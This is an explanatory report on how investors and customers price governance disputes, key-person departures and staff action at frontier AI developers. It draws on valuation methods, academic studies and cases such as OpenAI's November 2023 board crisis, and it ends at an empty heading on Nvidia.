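# How Investors and Customers Price Governance, Staff and Key-Person Risk at Frontier AI Developers

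## What governance, staff and key-person risk mean for an AI developer

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are the best known. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and xAI to the rocket maker SpaceX. In June 2026, the latest valuations were $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI, according to Rolfes (2026) in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook.

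A good part of that value depends on people and on the rules for who makes decisions. Shareholders, lenders and customers depend on these in different ways, so "price" here means more than a share price. It also includes contract terms, such as the right to leave early that a bank might demand when it buys an AI service.

### Three risks

Governance risk is the chance that a dispute over control, or the way a company divides control, damages its value or service. Suppose a developer's trustees and founders disagree about whether to release a new model. The trustees replace two directors, the founders sue, and for four months nobody has clear authority to approve the release.

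Key-person dependence is the extent to which a company's value or output would fall if one or a few particular people left. For example, if the four researchers who designed a developer's training method left to start a rival, the developer would keep the code but lose what they remember about which experiments failed and why.

Staff action is collective pressure by employees, such as a petition, a threat to resign together, union bargaining, a strike or a refusal to work on a project. For example, if 300 engineers refuse to work on a police force's contract and the managers cancel it, the police force has to find another supplier.

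These risks often occur together. OpenAI faced all three in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the employees sided with him.

In *Difference Makers*, a set of valuation slides from New York University's business school, key people include chief executives, scientists whose discoveries become products, and salespeople whose clients would follow them if they left. Such people matter more at small or young companies, at companies whose value comes from their own decisions (such as a media company rather than an oil producer), and where competitive advantages fade quickly. A frontier developer fits most of this description, but it is large, and only some of its advantages fade quickly. Rolfes puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability, at six to twelve months, but thinks customers' switching costs last longer. If that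 is right, losing top researchers threatens a developer's next model more than its existing contracts.

### Who holds control

In the simplest arrangement, each ordinary share carries one vote. Shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Unhappy shareholders can vote against the board or sell their shares.

Many founders keep control through shares with extra votes. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the form that US companies file before selling shares to the public, describes Class A shares with one vote and Class B shares with ten. Someone who owns 10% of a company with this structure, all in Class B shares, has about 53% of the votes if everyone else holds Class A shares. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, holds 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

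Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and against the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This status changes what directors may lawfully put ahead of profit, without changing voting power. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock.

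A body outside the ordinary shareholders can also hold control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of its board, while the founders are to hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. At OpenAI, a nonprofit holds special shares that let it choose almost the whole board, and it has final say on safety, as the Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026). The nonprofit also owns 26% of OpenAI's ordinary equity, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it loses money when the company does.

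No structure removes the risk altogether. A founder whom nobody can outvote is unlikely to lose a boardroom fight, but the company then depends more on that founder. In passages quoted by the personal-finance site Moneywise, SpaceX told investors that it is "highly dependent" on Musk and that he does not give it his full-time attention.

### From a dispute to a loss

Problems among a developer's leaders or research staff most obviously cost it money by delaying its work. SpaceX warns that competition for skilled engineers may raise its costs and affect its ability to meet development timelines. If a benchmark lead halves in six to twelve months, a developer that releases a model six months late could lose much of its advantage.

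Lost research knowledge is harder to see from outside. After a run of departures from xAI, Musk wrote in March 2026 that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter that SOC Investment Group, an investor organisation, wrote in response to SpaceX's filing. The group argued that the departures might call for impairment testing, an accounting check on whether an asset is still worth its recorded value, and complained that SpaceX had not discussed it. The group was asking for a figure, so outsiders can't tell from its letter how much knowledge xAI lost.

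Usage policies, the developer's rules on what customers may do with its models, can change with the leadership or under pressure from staff. A developer can also lose business when its leaders refuse to change them. Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced an order for all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

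Service can stop for reasons outside the developer. Anthropic rents about 325,000 processors from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under agreements that run to May 2029. After the first three months, either side can end them on 90 days' notice. Rolfes estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. One person controls SpaceX, which also owns xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. Anthropic's customers therefore bear some governance risk from SpaceX, even though they have no contract with it.

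Trouble at a developer can also cut off a source of funding. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, Revell (2026) reports that Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year because of concerns about AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Even without a quarrel or resignation, a decision by a company's leaders can postpone a large share sale, and investors who had counted on selling their stakes then have to wait.

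### Who bears the loss

Suppose a developer's business is worth $100 billion and it owes $10 billion, so its shareholders' stake is worth $90 billion. Its chief scientist leaves, and the business loses 30% of its value. The shareholders' stake falls to $60 billion, a loss of one third. The lenders are still owed $10 billion by a business worth $70 billion. Customers may notice nothing for a year, because the existing models keep running.

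Now suppose the same developer, after a staff petition, closes the accounts of all its customers in one industry, which brings in 1% of its revenue. Shareholders lose very little and lenders lose nothing. The customers lose a tool they may have built their own products around, and they must pay to test and install another. The harm to them depends largely on whether they have an exit plan, which is a prepared way to move to another supplier.

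Lenders are owed a fixed amount and gain nothing extra if the company triples in value, so they care most about whether it can pay on time. A developer that spends more than it earns may need money from new investors to make its payments. SpaceX, xAI's parent, lost $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Axios reported, and it warns investors about its "substantial level of indebtedness". A leadership dispute that deters new shareholders could hurt a lender to a company in that position more than one that delays a model.

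Some parties have more than one role. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest outside shareholders and, according to Rolfes, its largest sources of revenue. If either pulled back, Anthropic would lose a backer and a customer at the same time.

### Ways to put a price on the risk

An investor can price key-person risk by lowering the cash flow it expects. If a founder has a 20% chance of leaving, and the departure would cut all later cash flow by 30%, expected cash flow falls by 6%. If the required return stays the same, value also falls by 6%.

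Or the investor can demand a higher return. Rolfes's valuation of Anthropic uses a 12% cost of equity, which is the yearly return that shareholders require, and 3% growth in the long run. For a cash flow that grows for ever at a steady rate, the standard formula is:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (required return − growth rate)

With those figures the divisor is 9%, and the company is worth about 11.1 times its cash flow. An investor who wanted a 13% return because the board looked unstable would pay 10 times its cash flow, which is 10% less. Cutting every future payment by a tenth would have the same effect on the price.

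Valuation experts disagree about whether key-person risk should raise the required return at all. Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, gives the example of a business with 80 units of risk specific to it and 20 units from the wider market. An owner with all their wealth in the business bears all 100 units and wants a return that reflects them. Investors who hold many companies can ignore most of the 80, since bad luck at one company tends to offset good luck at another. On this reasoning, a pension fund should account for a founder's possible exit in its cash-flow forecast and leave the required return unchanged, while an employee with most of their savings in the company's shares has good reason to want a higher return. *Buy-Sell Agreements*, a guide for owners of private businesses, accepts that appraisers may include key-person risk in the required return, which suits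 its intended readers because their wealth is concentrated in one business. Either adjustment is defensible, but making both for the same risk counts it twice.

Appraisers of private companies often use a shortcut called the key person discount. *The Key Person Discount in Light of the Integrated Theory* gives the profession's definition as an amount or percentage deducted from the value of a stake for the actual or potential loss of a key person. According to *Difference Makers*, Shannon Pratt, who wrote a widely used text on private-company valuation, suggested 10% to 25% and left the choice almost entirely to the appraiser. *Buy-Sell Agreements* objects to such discounts when nobody explains the figure. If two appraisers agree that a company is worth $1,000 and one then deducts 25% on judgement alone, the owners are likely to end up in a dispute. The range is of little help for a frontier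 developer, because at Anthropic's June valuation the gap between a 10% and a 25% discount is about $145 billion.

*Difference Makers* proposes a more careful method of valuing the company with and without the person and taking the difference. For scientists and engineers whose skills others can replicate, the cost of hiring a replacement may be a good enough estimate. The difference can be negative, because some leaders destroy value and the company would be worth more without them, so not every departure justifies a discount.

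An investor or customer can also commit less money without asking for a lower price. A fund might buy half the stake it had planned, and a customer might give the developer only work that could be moved to another supplier within a week.

Contract terms can have a similar effect. SpaceX's lenders limit its dividends in their credit agreements, which keeps cash in the company that owes them money. Terms can also require a company to pay if it backs out of a deal. SpaceX has an option to buy the coding-software company Cursor, and it would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees if it ended that agreement, or if Cursor ended it because SpaceX had materially breached it.

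As a last resort, investors and customers can refuse to deal with the developer. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned that customers may delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protections, because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

### How investors and customers check

Due diligence is the checking an investor or customer does before committing money and repeats during the relationship. A large investor in a private company can ask for the charter, the shareholder agreements and the employment contracts of named people, and can interview managers. A member of the public who buys a few shares has to rely mainly on the prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. The questions can be specific. Before Anthropic's prospectus became public, Rolfes wanted to know whether the founders would hold extra votes and whether the Long-Term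 Benefit Trust would keep its status.

A vendor questionnaire is a standard list of questions that a customer sends a supplier to judge its risks. The customer's risk team reads the answers, asks for evidence where something looks weak, and then approves the purchase, rejects it or attaches conditions. Standard lists let a customer compare many suppliers with little effort. But the customer relies on the supplier's own answers and may miss a risk that the list leaves out.

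An attestation is an independent auditor's report, or a certificate, stating that a company meets listed criteria. It saves each customer the cost of its own inspection and is more credible than the supplier's word. But auditors test only against the listed criteria, so a clean report on passwords and backups is no evidence about whether the board and the founders work well together.

### Mentioned, measured or acted on

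Much of the evidence on these risks consists of warnings, which are easy to write. So it matters whether someone has only mentioned a risk, measured it or acted on it.

A mention is a statement that the risk exists. Prospectuses contain many of them, in passages called risk factors that each warn investors of a specific danger. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's. This doesn't mean Anthropic is four times as risky, since a full list of warnings also helps protect a company from later lawsuits.

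Measuring a risk means giving it a probability, a score or a sum of money. Rolfes scores Anthropic's governance 8.0 out of 10 and expects the prospectus to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5. This goes further than mentioning the risk, but Rolfes's estimates of the company's value vary with its margins and revenue, and Rolfes never converts the governance score into dollars.

Investors and customers act on a risk when they change a price, the size of a commitment or a contract, or stop dealing with the developer. They can do this without measuring the risk, as when a government orders its agencies to stop using a product. It is difficult to attribute an action to these risks, because a share price can fall for several reasons at once and a customer may ask every supplier for an exit clause. Much of this action is also private. Investors seldom announce that they rejected a deal because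 of a founder's contract, so the public record probably understates how often investors and customers act on these risks.

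## Measured effects at other companies

Frontier developers offer little data on these risks because they are few and young, and their shares did not trade publicly for most of their history. Economists have more data on other companies, where they have studied unequal voting rights, the deaths of chief executives and researchers, and strikes. How far their figures apply to an AI developer depends on which companies they sampled and what they measured.

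### How an event study works

An event study estimates an event's effect from the part of a share price change that the wider market doesn't explain. The researcher finds the date investors learned of the event, which may be before the official announcement if the news leaked, then chooses a window of days around that date. A short window includes less unrelated news but misses slow reactions.

The researcher then estimates what the share would have returned without the event, usually from its past relationship with the market:

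expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return on a day when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the difference between what happened and what the formula predicts:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Adding up the abnormal returns over the window gives the cumulative abnormal return.

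Suppose a listed developer with an α of zero and a β of 1.2 announces that its chief scientist has left. That day the market falls 1% and the developer's shares fall 5.2%. The expected return is −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −4%. The next day the market rises 0.5% and the shares rise 1.6%, which is 1 percentage point more than expected. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −3%. If the company was worth $100 billion before the announcement, investors seem to have valued the loss of the scientist at about $3 billion.

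Investors may also have been reacting to something else. If the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal return (a measure of its usual scatter) is 2 percentage points, that of the two-day total is about 2.8 points, so a fall of 3% is unremarkable. Across 100 unrelated departures, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.28 points, and an average fall of 3% would be very hard to attribute to chance. One departure at one AI developer is therefore weak evidence.

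The method also leaves out any effect that investors expected and had already priced in. Suppose a departure would cut a share's value from $100 to $90, and investors think the departure is 60% likely. The share already trades at $94, so the announcement lowers it by only 4.3%. Researchers can't apply the method directly to a private company such as OpenAI, whose shares have no daily exchange price.

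### Unequal voting rights

Because companies rarely change their share structure, much of the research on control compares companies' valuations. The usual measure is Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of its assets.

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, built a list of US companies with two classes of share. Insiders at these companies held on average about 60% of the votes but only 40% of the cash-flow rights (claims on profits). Company value rose with insiders' share of the cash-flow rights and fell with their share of the votes. The economists found that a portfolio of these companies earned no reliable abnormal return between 1995 and 2002, which they took as a sign that share prices already reflected the two-class structure.

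It is harder to tell whether the extra votes caused the lower value. Gompers and colleagues tried to find out with instruments, which are factors that make a company more likely to have two share classes but shouldn't affect its value in any other way. One was whether the company was named after a person. In a survey of the field, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) object that a personal name often means a founder or family is present, which can affect value directly. With the instruments, the effect of votes almost lost its statistical significance, while the effect of cash-flow rights mostly held up. On that evidence, investors have more reason to worry about a founder's small financial stake than about the founder's extra votes.

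A company's age seems to matter too. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, studied US companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. They matched 563 with unequal votes to single-class companies in the same industry that were similar in size and profitability and had listed within two years of them. At the end of the listing year, the average q was 3.20 for the companies with unequal votes and 2.81 for the others, a premium of 14%. The premium then shrank and became a discount seven to nine years after listing.

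The early premium depends on which companies are compared. In simple averages for the full sample, which included companies without a match, companies with unequal votes had a lower q from the start. Cremers and colleagues also accept that causation could run the other way, because founders whose companies are in high demand can insist on both extra votes and a high price. The premium at listing came from companies with relatively young founders still in management.

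Kim, Levit and Michaely, in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2019, revised 2026), came closer to isolating the cause by comparing US companies that switched to unequal voting rights with companies that kept a single share class, using data from 1971 to 2022. The two groups had moved in parallel before the switch. In the year of the switch, q at the switching companies rose by 0.21 relative to the others, but the gap had essentially disappeared after ten years. Their patent output rose and stayed higher. Kim and colleagues reason that founders work harder on projects tied to one company when shareholders can't dismiss them afterwards, but that secure founders also take more for themselves over time.

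In an event study, the average cumulative abnormal return was 2.9% when companies aged 12 years or less announced the switch. For older companies it was 3.5 percentage points lower, and so slightly negative.

For founders' contracts, Cremers and colleagues favour letting outside shareholders decide, about seven years after listing, whether founders keep their extra votes. Kim and colleagues warn that setting an expiry date on those votes weakens the founder's incentive from the start.

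Investors may also demand a higher return for accepting a founder's control. Adams and Ferreira report that Anderson and co-authors studied large and mid-sized US companies and found that holders of low-vote shares in family-controlled companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders in single-class companies without family control. Adding that to the 12% required return in Rolfes's valuation of Anthropic, with growth unchanged, would cut the price of the same cash flow by about 22%. That deduction is probably too large, because the extra return may have come from the founding families' skill, and Gompers and colleagues found no such extra return in their earlier sample.

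Unequal voting rights may protect a chief executive less than they appear to. Adams and Ferreira review work by Aran, Broughman and Pollman on venture-backed companies. The yearly chance that a chief executive left without the company being sold was 7.0% at companies with unequal voting rights and 7.6% at similar companies without them. Buyers acquired 16% of the first group and 32% of the second. The first group had only 79 companies, so these estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that shareholders lose more from missed takeovers than from executives who can't be dismissed.

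Frontier developers look most like the young, founder-led technology companies for which this evidence is favourable, but they are far larger. SpaceX listed at a value of $1.77 trillion. Cremers and colleagues found no single-class match for 132 of their 695 companies with unequal votes, mainly because single-class companies tended to be smaller. Musk holds about 42% of SpaceX's cash-flow rights, roughly 40 percentage points less than his share of the votes, compared with an average gap of 15 points at listing in the Cremers sample.

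The research is even less useful for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Economists usually attribute the discount to controllers enriching themselves at other shareholders' expense. Anthropic's shareholders have more reason to fear that the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, will put safety ahead of profit. Studies of founders' votes don't estimate how much that would cost them.

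### Loss of a chief executive

Boards often dismiss a chief executive when the company is already in trouble, so a fall in the share price may reflect the trouble rather than the departure. Sudden deaths avoid most of this problem because the board did not decide on the departure. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023, revised 2026) identified 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at listed US companies between 1980 and 2012. The average abnormal return was −1.72% on the day of the announcement and −1.02% over four days, though the four-day figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

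Those small averages combine large losses with large gains. In a tenth of cases the shares lost at least 13% over the four days, and in another tenth they gained at least 11%. The reaction varied with the kind of executive and company:

| Group | Average abnormal return over four days |
|---|---|
| Chief executives under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executives over 65 | +4.4% |
| Founders under 59 | −5.9% |
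| Founders over 65 | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |
| Companies listed in the past six years | −4.0% |
| Companies listed for longer | +0.7% |

The gains fit the point in *Difference Makers* that some companies would be worth more without their leader. Jenter and colleagues think that many older founders stay because nobody can remove them. Losses as large as the traditional key person discount of 10% to 25% were uncommon at these listed companies, and gains of similar size were about as frequent as those losses.

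Investors' first reactions to a chief executive's death helped predict whether the company would fail. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable companies, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. An earlier study by Fee, Hadlock and Pierce found no unusual change in performance after 109 deaths. Jenter and colleagues also found no change on average, but the changes at individual companies were unusually large in both directions. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017) found in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* that reactions to unexpected deaths grew markedly between 1950 and 2009, so older samples may understate how much investors now think a chief executive matters.

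*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) measured the effect of leaders' temporary absences by combining hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies. A ten-day hospital stay by the chief executive cut operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. The effect was about half as large for other senior managers. It was larger for younger chief executives, in fast-growing businesses and in industries with highly educated staff.

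Poor results might make an executive ill, or an executive might put off treatment until business was slow or leave hospital early because the company was thriving. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore ran separate checks on illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress and on the deadliest diseases, for which few people delay treatment. To account for early returns to work, they predicted the length of each stay from how often the same diagnosis led to a long stay across Denmark. The result held. It is some of the best evidence available on how a leader's divided attention might harm a company, which matters at SpaceX because Musk doesn't work there full time. But the sample was made up of small and medium-sized companies, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, and such companies have fewer people who can stand in for the boss.

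The share price results are also hard to transfer because of differences in company size. If Anthropic's chief executive died suddenly, the average for small companies would imply a loss of about $65 billion at the June valuation, and the average for large companies would imply a gain of about $15 billion. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because half of the companies in the full set of deaths, sudden or not, had assets of $92 million or less, and age, company size and the other recorded characteristics together explained only a small part of the differences between cases. Deaths also don't move anyone to a competitor and rarely begin with a fight over control, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a boardroom dispute.

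### Loss of researchers and early staff

Much of a developer's key-person risk comes from people below the chief executive, whose departures investors may never hear about. Researchers studying the loss of such people have mostly measured patents, papers, jobs and revenue rather than share prices.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used US tax and patent records to study the deaths of 4,714 inventors aged 60 or under. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age who had the same number of patent applications, then compared the two inventors' co-inventors. Eight years later, the dead inventors' co-inventors earned 4% less than the comparison group. Their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower.

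Most of the lost output was work the partners would have done together. The loss was larger where they had collaborated closely, and it seems to have come more from losing experience built up over several joint projects than from losing an unusually good initial match. Jaravel and colleagues found no similar damage among the dead inventor's other colleagues. For an AI developer, this suggests that losing one researcher hurts a small group for years while most of the company carries on. But the 4% is a loss of income to the surviving inventors, so investors can't treat it as a fall in the company's value.

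Losing an academic star has a similar effect. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss was mainly among people working on the same ideas, and was much smaller among those who only worked nearby or knew the star socially. MIT News, reporting on an early draft, said the decline began only several years after the death. An event study with a four-day window can detect such a delayed loss only if investors foresee it.

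Inside Higher Ed reported on a later study of 452 life scientists. After the scientists died, their collaborators also published less, but outsiders moved in and the fields grew. The researchers suggested that newcomers are reluctant to challenge a leading figure who is still alive. The growth is good for science but less reassuring to shareholders, since the newcomers may work for a competitor.

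Early employees can be as hard to replace as famous ones. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (2023), by Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, compared about 25,000 US startups that lost a member of their first-year team to an early death with similar startups that did not. Losing an early employee who was not a founder cut jobs and revenue by about 6%, and the gap remained ten years later. The death of someone hired in the second year caused a dip that reversed within two or three years. Choi and colleagues argue that the first team has routines and unwritten knowledge that a new hire can't supply. The effect was stronger in smaller teams, so the 6% probably overstates the effect of losing one early employee at a developer that now employs thousands.

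These estimates all come from deaths, but AI researchers usually leave for another job. A researcher who resigns can hand over work first or come back later, but can also take colleagues along. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found that inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new company when their employer went bankrupt, and that those who moved together became more productive. If the same happens when a team leaves a healthy developer, the developer loses several people who work together at once and a rival gains a working group, so estimates based on single deaths would be too low.

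### Strikes, unions and satisfied staff

*The Impact of Strikes on Shareholder Equity* (Becker and Olson, 1986) found that US strikes of at least 1,000 workers between 1962 and 1982 reduced shareholder equity by 4.1% on average. Nearly two thirds of the loss came after the strike was announced, so investors had anticipated some of the damage but underestimated it.

A factory loses output on the first day of a strike, but an AI developer's existing models could keep serving customers for some time with few staff at work. The strike would probably disrupt work on the next model first. Becker and Olson's 4.1% estimate therefore applies more to car plants and steel mills than to research laboratories.

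*Long-Run Impacts of Unions on Firms* (Lee and Mas, 2012) examined union elections at listed US companies from 1961 to 1999. After a union win, the company's shares fell in total value by about $40,500 per worker in the new bargaining unit. The full loss took 15 to 18 months to appear, so a short event study would have missed it.

The same paper also compared narrow union wins with narrow losses, where chance largely decides the result, and found an effect close to zero. The negative effect was larger where more workers had voted for the union, perhaps because a union with strong support can win more from the employer. An investor who applied the average to every vote would overstate the cost of a close one and understate the cost of a near-unanimous one.

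At $40,500 each, the total for 1,000 AI staff is about $40 million, which is trivial beside a valuation of $965 billion, even after adjusting for inflation. Higher pay is also unlikely to be the main cost. Few unions in these samples bargained over how customers used the product, which is a central issue in the union campaign at Google DeepMind. If staff forced a developer to give up a government contract, the loss would depend on the contract's value and how other customers reacted, so the number of union members would be a poor guide to it.

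Satisfied employees also seem to benefit shareholders. Edmans (2011), in *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?*, tracked the companies on a published list of the 100 best US employers from 1984 to 2009. Their shares returned 3.5% a year more than four standard risk factors could explain, and 2.1% a year more than shares of other companies in the same industries. The companies also beat profit forecasts unusually often. Edmans concluded that investors were slow to price good staff relations, even when a well-known list had already identified the companies that had them.

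Investors could be just as slow to notice discontent at an AI developer. A workplace survey may not help them much, because well-paid researchers who like their jobs and colleagues can still threaten to resign over a military contract.

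## Market reactions to leadership disputes and departures

OpenAI lost its chief executive and reinstated him within five days in November 2023, and several other AI developers have since lost founders or well-known researchers. Most of these companies had no listed shares at the time, so the evidence on how investors reacted comes from funding rounds, employee share sales and the share prices of listed companies with a stake in a developer. The chipmaker Nvidia also lost and reinstated its chief executive in November 2026, and its shares traded throughout.

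### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit business. Investors had no say in who sat on the board, and OpenAI warned them in its operating agreement to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had no board seat, although it had committed about $13 billion.

The board had six members. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, held two of the seats. The other four members were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November those four dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the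 public did.

The directors gave no examples, so staff and investors had to guess what Altman had done. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. In March 2024, OpenAI published the main conclusion of a law firm's review, which found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down and that concerns about product safety or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal.

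Talks to bring Altman back failed on the Sunday. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team.

On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter to the board threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and Brockman and then stepped down. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the end of the day. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

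Microsoft's job offer made the threat much more credible. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a position to every OpenAI employee, so staff could leave and keep working together without losing their income. The employees also had money at stake. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which the company could hardly have completed without its chief executive and most of its staff. The signatures therefore don't show how much of the support came from loyalty to Altman.

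Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat.

The technology news site The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic over the weekend. OpenAI's service kept running, and it is not publicly known how many of these customers moved any work.

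### Microsoft's shares and the employee share sale

Microsoft was the only large investor in OpenAI whose shares traded every day and whose business depended heavily on OpenAI's models. Its closing prices moved as follows:

| Trading day | Main news | Microsoft | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Board dismisses Altman | −1.7% | +0.1% |
| Monday 20 November | Microsoft's job offer and the staff letter | +2.1% | +0.7% |
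| Tuesday 21 November | Talks continue | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| Wednesday 22 November | OpenAI announces Altman's return | +1.3% | +0.4% |

Over the four days, Microsoft gained about 0.4% and the market gained 1.1%, a gap too small to distinguish from the stock's normal variation. Friday's fall is more noticeable, but the figure mostly covers trading before the news, because OpenAI made its announcement only about half an hour before the market closed.

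Monday's rise in Microsoft's share price makes it hard to use Microsoft as a stand-in for OpenAI. If most of OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, OpenAI would have lost most of its value, but Microsoft would have gained a leading research team without paying for the company. From Sunday night, bad news for OpenAI was therefore no longer clearly bad news for Microsoft's shareholders. Microsoft's share price is evidence of how investors thought the crisis would affect Microsoft, and it can't be used to estimate the damage to OpenAI.

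OpenAI's employee share sale is more direct evidence of how investors priced the leadership crisis. In October 2023, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times the valuation at which investors had bought shares that spring. Sam Altman's dismissal in November put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. The New York Times reported in February 2024 that the completed deal valued OpenAI at $80 billion or more.

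The buyers didn't demand a large discount, although they could have walked away. This suggests that they thought OpenAI was worth at least roughly the agreed price, but it doesn't show that they thought the crisis was harmless. For example, a buyer who privately valued the company at $120 billion in October and $95 billion in December would have lowered their valuation by about a fifth and still been glad to pay the agreed price. Altman was also back in charge when the sale took place, so the buyers didn't have to value OpenAI without him.

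On 25 September 2024, Murati and two senior research leaders, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, announced that they were leaving OpenAI. A week later the company closed a funding round at a $157 billion valuation, close to the $150 billion that news outlets had reported before the departures. Investors apparently didn't see the loss of those three people as a reason to renegotiate the price.

### Founders and researchers who left

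Safe Superintelligence should be an extreme case of key-person dependence. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in 2024, after leaving OpenAI. It had no product, so its investors were mostly paying for a few people and their ideas. In April 2025 they valued it at $32 billion. Gross, then chief executive, left on 29 June 2025 and went to Meta. Sutskever replaced him as chief executive.

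A new funding round would have tested how much Gross mattered to investors. But in an interview that November, Sutskever said the company had raised $3 billion, the same total as before Gross left. The $32 billion valuation therefore dated from before his departure and was not updated for at least five months afterward, so the lack of change is not evidence that investors were unconcerned.

Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in October. In November Bloomberg reported that the company was discussing a new round at about $50 billion, so his exit had evidently not deterred investors. On 14 January 2026 Murati announced that Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, was leaving. OpenAI said the same day that it had hired Zoph, along with Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam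 Schoenholz, an early researcher.

When the three left, the company's last completed round had valued it at $12 billion, and a $50 billion valuation was under discussion. A lower price in a later deal would be hard to interpret, because buyers might have marked the company down for the departures, for slow sales, or because they had become less keen on AI start-ups in general.

Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has a daily share price. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that two of the laboratory's best-known researchers announced their exits within 48 hours in June 2026. On 18 June, Noam Shazeer, who helped build Google's early chatbot LaMDA, said he was going to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, then said he was joining Anthropic. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, had already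 left to start his own company.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% on Monday 22 June, which Kahn attributes to the departures. The timing fits, at least for Jumper's departure, because US markets were closed the previous Friday for a public holiday. But a Fortune headline on 23 June described markets tumbling worldwide as investors changed their expectations of US interest rates. The departures may have caused only part of Alphabet's fall, and it is not yet known how much.

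The sum involved is also a reason for doubt. Alphabet first reached a market value of $4 trillion in January 2026, and 5% of that is $200 billion. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back from his start-up, Character.ai, and included a licence to its technology. It is hard to believe that two researchers' future work was worth more than 70 times that payment.

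More plausibly, investors treated the exits as evidence about DeepMind's prospects. Kahn notes that its models had lost their top places on public rankings and that it was releasing new ones more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic. Shazeer and Jumper presumably knew more about those prospects than outsiders did. If shareholders saw their departures as a bad sign, the shares could have fallen by far more than the cost of replacing the two researchers.

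### Nvidia's chief executive leaves and returns

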